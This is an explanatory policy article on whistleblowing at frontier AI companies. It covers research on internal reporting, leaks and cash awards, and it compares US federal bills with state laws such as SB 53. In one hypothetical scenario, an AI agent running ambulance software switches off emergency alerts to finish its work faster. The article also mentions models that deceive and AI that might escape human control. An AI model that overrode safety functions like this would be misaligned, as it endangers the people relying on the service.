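Many whistleblowers report to their employer first. Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos (2019) found that half of those who sued over fraud against the government had done so. Among people who received whistleblower awards from the SEC, three-quarters had, according to the commission's 2021 report to Congress.

Stubben and Welch's *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020) examined nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. Their summary of an earlier draft, *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), reported that companies whose use of their systems was one standard deviation above average had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements. These companies did not have more employees going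 to regulators. A high number of reports may therefore mean that staff trust the system, rather than that the company has more to hide.

The study does not prove that the reports prevented lawsuits, since a well-run company might both encourage complaints and attract fewer claims. Many of the reports also concerned matters such as harassment or theft, which executives have little reason to defend. Acting on a safety researcher's objection to the company's main product a week before launch would cost the company much more. Lawsuits are also a poor measure of whether reporting works in AI, because a near miss with a model may leave no injured person to sue.

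Whistleblowers who end up in court describe a very different experience. *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, by Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos, studied people who had sued under the False Claims Act, a federal law that lets individuals sue over fraud against the government and keep part of the money recovered. According to these employees, their companies opened an internal investigation in only 6% of cases and tried to cover up the problem in 10%. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because someone whose employer fixed the problem would rarely go on to sue.

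### Does protection persuade people to speak?

Legal protection alone may not change much. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that employees exposed more fraud after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave them new protection from retaliation. Financial support for people who lose their jobs seems to work better. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) found that workers sent regulators more complaints about unsafe workplaces after large increases in unemployment benefits. Regulators also found more violations and imposed more penalties, so at least some of the additional complaints had merit.

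This is probably the closest parallel to AI safety, because the workers were reporting danger rather than missing money. But unemployment benefits would mean little to a researcher with $2 million in unvested shares. A comparable measure for that researcher would have to protect the equity.

In 2019 and 2020, laws in California, New Jersey and Illinois stopped employers from using secrecy agreements to hide certain kinds of misconduct. Holstead, Huang and Pinto (2025), in *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News*, studied 2,293 listed companies, comparing those based in the three states with those elsewhere. After the laws took effect, the press published about one more article a year on each affected company, up from an average of roughly 16. The new coverage was more negative and cited employees more often. Financial news did not change.

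Other researchers found similar effects outside the press. The Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026) reports that employees on the review site Glassdoor mentioned harassment 24% more often after the same laws, and that average ratings of employers fell by about 6%. *Building Human Capital* cites work by Cheng and colleagues showing that limits on these agreements led to substantially more workplace safety inspections prompted by whistleblowers. Narrower secrecy agreements therefore seem to help regulators as well as reporters. But the state laws concerned misconduct, and an AI employee may be worried about something legal.

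Speaking up still often harms an employee's career. In the lawsuits that Dey and colleagues studied, more than a third of the employees said the company had fired them, and only 21% of cases involved no retaliation. The researchers estimated, partly from neighbourhood income data, that whistleblowers earned 7% to 9% less than similar colleagues up to ten years later. Rank-and-file employees bore most of this loss. A data worker who checks a chatbot's answers has fewer options after losing a job than a well-known AI researcher, who may find another quickly.

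### Do AI employees know and trust their reporting channels?

The available evidence suggests that many employees of frontier AI companies do not know about or understand their employer's whistleblowing system, but it cannot show how many. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) interviewed current and former employees and contractors of these companies. Its paper *AI Companies*, which calls on companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, reports that a large share did not know about the system or did not understand it. Some suspected that a report would achieve nothing or would be a trap. One respondent to AIWI's anonymous survey expected "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. A former insider said that managers were automatically told when someone took training on internal whistleblowing.

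AIWI gives no sample size for the interviews or the survey, and it campaigns for stronger protection. People with bad experiences may also have been more likely to take part. The same problem affects its finding that no respondent was confident that government would understand and act on a concern.

A newer AIWI survey has a clearer method. AIWI asks staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI about the concerns they could raise, the channels open to them and what holds them back. Coventry University's ethics board approved the survey. Respondents don't have to name their employer, so the organisers include questions that only an insider could easily answer and check for inconsistent replies. AIWI plans to publish a report. Because the respondents are anonymous volunteers, the results cannot represent everyone at the six companies.

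Companies' own answers are no substitute for employee disclosures. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) asked AI companies 16 questions about their whistleblowing policies. The answers can show whether a hotline exists, but not whether an engineer would dare to use it. Employees may have good reason to hesitate. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, reports at OpenAI went through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company.

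### The case against leaks

According to The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*, AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have lobbied against bills that would protect whistleblowers, arguing that trade secrets could get out. That argument is weak against confidential reports to an attorney general but much stronger against leaks to the press, because competitors can read what is published. A company that spent a year finding a cheaper way to train models could quickly lose its advantage, even if the employee leaked the method only to show that it was dangerous.

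A leaked account of a security breach, like a published incident report, can help attackers if the flaw has not been fixed. The employee who leaks it may not know which details are dangerous. A careful reporter can leave out technical details and ask the company for comment, which gives the company a chance to point out real hazards. That safeguard is lost when someone posts the whole document online.

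Leakers choose what the public sees. If nine memos support a product and one objects, a worried employee may leak only the objection. Holstead and colleagues found more negative coverage after secrecy agreements became weaker, but no change in positive coverage. Leakers' motives can also be mixed. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) found signs of a grudge in at least a third of 30 well-known whistleblowing cases, although at least 87% of the whistleblowers had moral reasons.

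The company can answer a selective leak by publishing the other nine memos, and it has a communications department to make its case. Negative information is also not necessarily misleading. In Holstead's study, investors reacted more strongly to the negative articles, which suggests they learned something new from them. However, a falling share price does not prove that an article is accurate.

Even a genuine document can mislead readers who don't know its history. It might be a rejected draft, or describe a model that changed before release. In April 2025, insiders told journalists that OpenAI had cut safety evaluations from months to days. The company might have been careless, or it might have automated slow work, and readers would need to see the testing procedures to know which. Reporters can reduce the risk of misleading readers by finding a second source, and companies can help by explaining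 the decision, but the explanation may contain trade secrets.

The objection about candour is especially important in safety work. Evidence that a model is deceptive may begin as one strange result, and someone on the team needs to write "I think this model is hiding something" long before anyone is sure. People who expect their messages to appear in a newspaper may raise such doubts only in conversation, or not at all. There seems to be no study of whether leaks have had this effect at AI companies. Aggressive leak investigations could also silence people. AIWI describes reports that OpenAI's security team used a special version of ChatGPT to compare leaked articles with staff messages and documents.

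Finally, a journalist has no duty to investigate. An editor may drop a story because it is too technical, and a chatbot that flirts with children is easier to turn into news than a flaw in an evaluation of sabotage. Unlike a journalist, an official can demand evidence, but may have no clear duty to do so. LawAI notes that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over the catastrophic risks that California employees may report. In such a case, publicity may persuade officials to act.

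### When secrecy protects the public

Some leaks are dangerous because of what other people could do with the information. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring and may be able to train away its refusals to help with weapons or cyberattacks. The developer cannot recall the copies. A list of prompts that get a model to explain how to make a poison could also be misused, even if a tester wrote it to prove that the safeguards were failing.

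Strong confidentiality rules for this kind of material are part of AI safety. Companies need to limit who can open it, record who does, and punish people who take it without permission. An exception for any employee who sincerely believed the public should know would be hard to reconcile with these rules, because a thief could claim the same motive.

This argument does not justify the much broader agreements that many employers use. Holstead and colleagues cite a study of employment contracts that came to light in trade secret lawsuits, which found that 97% covered everything the employer considered confidential and 40% made no exceptions, even for information that was already public. A rule can protect model weights without stopping someone from revealing that managers skipped a test, and an official can usually investigate that claim without the weights.

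### What could work better than a leak?

Critics of leaks and supporters of whistleblowers both have reasons to want a reporting channel that is confidential, has expert staff and can act on what employees disclose. The main proposals differ in which of these features they provide.

| Proposal | Who supports it | How it would work |
|---|---|---|
| **A staffed government office** | Beri and Baker | One office for the whole AI industry would receive tips, including anonymous ones, and investigate them |
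| **Protected talks with outside experts** | The Right to Warn signatories; Ganz and Koch on protection for evaluators | Employees could take concerns to an independent organisation, and evaluators could warn a board or regulator despite a secrecy agreement |
| **Advice before a report** | Beri and Baker; AIWI | An adviser would help employees judge whether they had reasonable grounds and which channel to use |
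| **Cash awards** | Beri and Baker; Julie Menin, Speaker of the New York City Council | Whistleblowers would receive a share of any penalty that followed from their report |

The SEC's whistleblower programme is the model for a government office. It has awarded more than $2.2 billion to over 444 people since 2012, according to LawAI. LawAI expects whistleblowers to remain a key source of information on AI even if governments introduce audits and incident reports.

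An AI office could also learn from the programme's problems. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 whistleblowers. Beri and Baker cite critics who estimate that 30 to 50 people sort the tips, or about 500 or more tips each. An AI office would probably receive far fewer, but specialists might need weeks to check one claim about a deceptive model. The office would also need publicity. Heese and Leonelli (2025) point out in *The Effects of Regulators’ Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* that employees often do not know about such programmes or doubt that regulators will investigate.

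An office that only enforced existing rules would still not cover dangers that break no law. To cover them, legislators would have to let the office investigate a credible risk before anyone had broken the law. They would also have to decide what it could order a company to do.

Outside evaluators already have some of the expertise that officials lack. On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman said it was "a great idea" to give them "employee-like access", according to Koch and two co-writers. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers. Nobody has tested whether legal protection for these conversations would reveal more dangers, but financial auditors offer a useful comparison. Dyck and colleagues found that auditors exposed 6% of frauds before October 2002, when an accounting standard gave them more responsibility for finding fraud, and 24% afterwards. Other reforms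 and the collapse of Enron may explain part of the increase. Auditors who exposed a fraud were also more likely to lose the client.

An AI evaluator that depends on a developer for access or fees has the same reason to keep quiet, so it would need both a duty to report serious dangers and protection when it does. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes, however, that extending protection to contractors and third parties may require developers to set up more reporting channels and legal arrangements. Evaluators would also have to guard what they learn at least as carefully as the developer does.

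An advice service is a more modest proposal, and there is little evidence for it. Beri and Baker cite a study in which 13 of 26 whistleblowers in the pharmaceutical industry reported stress-related health problems, and they think that distress led many people to make poor decisions. AIWI reviewed more than 70 AI and technology cases and published 22. In all six with named whistleblowers, the person tried internal channels first and the company later changed something. But AIWI chose which cases to publish and did not ask the companies for their accounts, so the results cannot show that early advice makes success more likely.

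Advice could still help employees work out whether the law protects them. California protects an employee who has "reasonable cause" to fear a catastrophic risk, but the employee must judge alone whether their fear meets that standard, or find a lawyer. Charities such as AIWI already help people find free legal and technical advice. A public adviser's opinion might carry more weight in court, although it would not bind a judge unless the law said so. The law would also need to protect employees who ask for advice, because an employer might punish them for asking.

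Cash awards have the strongest evidence behind them. In the sample collected by Dyck and colleagues, employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where fraud often involves government money and so employees can claim rewards, compared with 14% in other industries. *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) examined the effects of court rulings that made rewards more generous. After the rulings, more people sued, and a larger percentage of the cases settled or won the government's support, which is hard to explain if the money mainly attracted false claims.

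Awards may also deter wrongdoing. Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?* describes Philip Berger and Heemin Lee's analysis of more than 1,800 companies. They estimated that the awards Congress introduced for securities cases in 2010 reduced the likelihood of accounting fraud by 12% to 22%. Because nobody can observe undetected fraud, they used a score that predicts misstatements from a company's accounts.

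Opponents argue that awards attract weak claims and encourage people to bypass the company. Only 30% of the lawsuits in the 2019 sample from Heese and colleagues settled. Money can also weaken moral motives, and Berger, Perreault and Wainberg (2017) warn in *Hijacking the Moral Imperative* that it can discourage reporting. Beri and Baker consider the experimental evidence on whether it does mixed. On weak claims, they argue that false reports do little damage if officials can reject them, which is another reason to fund enough staff.

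For AI, the size of the penalty is a more serious obstacle. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects, and only when that exceeds $1 million. The largest penalty under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation, so a single violation would not qualify under the same rule. Even without that minimum, the award would be at most $300,000, much less than many AI researchers could lose in equity. Someone who warned about a lawful danger would receive nothing, because there would be no penalty to share.

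## Would federal law strengthen or displace the state protections?

No federal law gives private-sector employees a general right to warn of a danger. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* recounts how Congress has passed whistleblower laws for one industry or kind of wrongdoing at a time, such as nuclear energy in 1978. It has not passed one for AI. Bills before Congress would fill this gap, but one draft would also override some of the state laws.

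### What does federal law protect now?

The federal laws most useful to AI employees concern fraud on investors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report such fraud. Congress extended it to those companies' subsidiaries in 2010, and the Supreme Court held in 2014 that it also covers employees of their contractors (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). The Sarbanes-Oxley Act could therefore help employees of a firm that tests models for Google or Meta if they report that the client is deceiving its shareholders.

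The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 covers private companies too, but protects only people who have reported a possible securities violation to the SEC. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018) that telling a manager is not enough.

Employees of federal contractors have broader protection. They can report a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" to Congress, an inspector general or a responsible manager. A similar law covers defence contractors, which could help staff at AI companies that work for the Defense Department. But it is unclear how closely the danger must relate to the government work, or whether every kind of agreement with the government counts as a contract.

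### What changes when an AI company goes public?

Anthropic has filed a prospectus to sell shares to the public. Sarbanes-Oxley will cover the company directly once the registration of those shares takes effect. From then on, an employee who tells a manager that Anthropic is deceiving investors will have a federal claim if the company retaliates.

A company's safety promises could support a fraud report. Suppose a prospectus states that the company tests every model for dangerous abilities before release, and an engineer learns that it skipped the tests for one model. The engineer could report the skipped tests as fraud if they reasonably believed that the company was deliberately misleading investors about something important to them. If fired for the report, the engineer would have 180 days to complain to the Labor Department.

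A listing would not help an employee who warns about a danger the company has already admitted, such as the risk of extinction that Senator Moreno raised with Anthropic. The more frankly a company describes such a risk to investors, the harder it is for an employee to claim that the company defrauded them about it.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced this bill, S. 1792, in May 2025. According to U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), it covers current and former employees and independent contractors in any job. It has no threshold for a company's revenue or computing power. They could report:

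- a violation of federal law connected with AI;
- a "failure to appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security;
- a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire advanced AI technology.

LawAI considers the protection for reporting dangers the most important part of the bill. The provision on security lapses would also help, because an engineer could report poorly guarded model weights without having to predict how many people might be hurt if they were stolen.

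An employee would have to complain to the Labor Department before suing. If the department had not reached a final decision within 180 days, the employee could take the case to a federal jury. The bill uses the same burden of proof as California law.

The bill gives employees at least three years to sue, but they must first file a complaint under the procedures of an aviation whistleblower law, which allows only 90 days to file. Unless Congress clarifies the point, an employee who relied on the longer limit could lose the claim.

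Twenty-two groups backed the bill in a letter to the chairman of the committee responsible for it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, on the bill tracker PolicySoup, still lists the bill in that committee. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

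### The defence amendment and the Great American AI Act

In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the protections their best chance of a vote, because Congress treats the defence bill as one it must pass. They also said the amendment added contractors, although S. 1792 already covered them.

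Filing an amendment does not guarantee a vote. The Congressional Record (2026) for 24 June lists dozens of amendments to the defence bill, each "ordered to lie on the table", meaning it waits unless a senator calls it up. By early December there was no clear sign that the Senate had adopted the whistleblower amendment.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. Its whistleblower section copies much of S. 1792 but defines an "AI violation" only as a breach of federal law. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls it a serious defect that the section doesn't protect reports of dangers that break no law. He argues that the section would add little because state laws already protect reports of violations.

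The text, published as Office of Rep. Obernolte's *The Great American AI Act* (2026), is less clear than that, because it also protects "any other lawful disclosure" under two paragraphs of the law on federal employees, one of which covers substantial and specific dangers. An AI employee could argue that the draft extends this protection to AI employees, but the employer would answer that those paragraphs apply only to government staff. Bullock reports that Trahan's office may be willing to add protection for reporting dangers.

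The draft was meant to invite comments, and its sponsors do not seem to have formally introduced it by early December. Many observers doubted it would get through committee, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*.

| | S. 1792 | Defence bill amendment | Draft Great American AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who may speak** | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Employees and contractors | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
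| **Dangers that break no law** | Covered, if the company has failed to respond appropriately | Covered | Doubtful |
| **To whom** | Supervisors, colleagues who can act, regulators, law enforcement and members of Congress | Recipients inside and outside the company | The same as S. 1792 |
| **Forced arbitration** | Barred | Barred | Barred |
| **Remedies** | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, other losses and legal fees | Similar to S. 1792 | The same as S. 1792 |
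| **Status in December 2026** | In a Senate committee | Proposed; no clear sign of adoption | Discussion draft |

### A danger that California's AI law misses

Suppose a tester in California finds that an AI agent managing software for an ambulance service sometimes switches off emergency alerts to finish its work faster. The tester reasonably believes this could kill up to 20 people in a year. The company has broken no law, and its managers decide to release the agent unchanged.

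The tester can describe the fault, how it would cause harm and who is at risk, so the danger should count as substantial and specific under S. 1792. The danger falls below SB 53's 50-person threshold. Even if the tester expected 60 deaths, SB 53 would probably not cover it, because the deaths would occur in separate emergencies and not in a single incident.

In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a federal appeals court applied the "substantial and specific" test to a police chief's warning that cuts in patrols had led to more traffic accidents. The court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. The ambulance fault fits that test well. An employee who feared that AI would escape human control at some unknown date would have much more difficulty showing that the harm might happen soon.

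### What do the bills' supporters still want changed?

Gitau and colleagues support S. 1792 but object to the words "failure to appropriately respond". They say a whistleblower would have to show both that there was a danger and that the company's response was inadequate, which no comparable law requires. If the ambulance software's maker had added a warning to its manual, it could argue that it had responded appropriately. They somewhat overstate the problem, because the bill protects anyone who reasonably believes the response was inadequate, but the phrase would still give employers another point to dispute.

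The bill also covers violations of federal law but not state law. To be protected, an employee who told Congress that a company had broken a promise in its safety framework would need to connect the broken promise to a federal violation or a danger. Gitau and colleagues propose adding violations of state AI laws and expressly naming state regulators as recipients of reports.

Gitau and colleagues also want to protect outside evaluators' staff, whom the bill might not protect from the AI company whose model they test. They propose covering anyone to whom a developer gives access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

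Double back pay may not include unvested shares, and a court might consider their value too speculative. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to state expressly that taking back someone's equity can be unlawful retaliation.

Gitau and colleagues recommend several other changes:

- A company could not threaten an employee's immigration status, which matters to researchers whose visas depend on their employer.
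- A company could not use a secrecy agreement to discourage reports, as the SEC's rule already provides for securities violations.
- A company that retaliated could face a penalty of up to 1% of its worldwide annual revenue. For a company with $500 million in revenue, that would be $5 million, or 500 times California's maximum of $10,000.
- An employee could go public if other channels had failed or the danger was imminent and serious.

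The last change would be the hardest to agree on, because it would extend protection to some leaks.

### Which state laws would survive?

Federal law preempts, or overrides, a state law when Congress expressly says so or when a court finds that the two conflict. S. 1792 contains no clause overriding state whistleblower laws, so it would probably add to them. In *English v. General Electric* (1990), the Supreme Court similarly let a nuclear-safety whistleblower bring a state claim even though federal law also protected her.

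The draft Great American AI Act would stop states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. It would exempt laws that apply generally and laws on what happens once a model is deployed. The ban would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it, but the draft's whistleblower section has no expiry date.

In her office's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), Congresswoman Lori Trahan, the draft's co-sponsor, lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois AI Act among the laws it would "federalize". She also says general labour and workplace protections would survive, which should include sections 1102.5 and 740.

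The whistleblower sections of the AI laws are harder to classify. California could argue that they regulate how a company treats its staff, not how it develops models. A company could answer that the sections apply only to frontier developers and are part of an Act about frontier AI. Bullock expects courts to look at a law's practical effect, which might save the whistleblower sections because a company can obey them without changing how it trains or tests a model.

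| State law | Likely effect of the draft |
|---|---|
| **California's section 1102.5** | Survives |
| **SB 53's whistleblower sections** | Uncertain |
| **New York's section 740** | Survives |
| **Illinois Whistleblower Act, main protections** | Survive |
| **Illinois Whistleblower Act, new sentence on AI Act violations** | Uncertain, and of little use if the AI Act's duties no longer apply |
| **Illinois AI Act's whistleblower section** | Uncertain |

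Employees in California have the most to lose. If federal law displaced SB 53's whistleblower sections, section 1102.5 would still protect reports of legal violations, including violations of the new duties in the federal draft. But a safety researcher who reported a catastrophic risk that broke no law would have no state protection, and might have none under the federal draft. New York's and Illinois's general laws would still cover reports of that danger.

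Covered employees could also lose the anonymous channel for reporting concerns and the notices about their rights. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the draft requires neither.

### Can the president override a state law?

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told federal agencies to consider other ways to restrict those laws, including conditions on broadband funding. The order does not itself repeal any state law, so employees can still rely on SB 53.

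The privacy group EPIC argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). EPIC is right about executive orders, but agencies can sometimes override state law if Congress has given them the authority. No agency has clear authority to override state protections for AI whistleblowers.

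The Justice Department could still ask a court to strike down SB 53, for example by arguing that it burdens interstate commerce too heavily. That argument would be weaker against the whistleblower sections than against the duties on developers, because states have long regulated how employers treat workers within their borders. The best-known court dispute may offer little guidance on whistleblower protections, because it concerns Colorado's AI law, which dealt mainly with biased decisions by AI systems.

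### Should there be one national rule?

Obernolte and Trahan argue in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that the risks of AI do not stop at state borders. AI companies also employ people in more than one state. Under a national rule, two colleagues who discovered the same danger would have the same rights even if one worked in San Francisco and the other in Texas. Bullock adds that the federal government has far more capacity than any state to handle complex technical and national security problems. A federal office could use that capacity to check an employee's warning about a model.

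The main argument for keeping the state rules is that states have passed them, while Congress has considered many AI bills but enacted few. Bullock considers the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written. He fears it would block better state laws for three years and leave an inadequate federal standard in place longer.

Congress could set minimum whistleblower protections and let states offer more, as S. 1792 appears to do. Large employers already follow several sets of rules on wages, leave and dismissal, though companies might object to doing the same for whistleblower protections. The case for uniformity is stronger for safety tests and incident reports, because different state requirements could make a company repeat the same technical work.

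In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a much broader override of state AI laws, a proposed ten-year moratorium, from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the White House has resisted strict federal requirements on AI companies. This resistance makes it harder to agree on what would replace the state laws. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the differences between states to outlast the November 2026 elections, but thinks the new Congress could still produce a federal standard.
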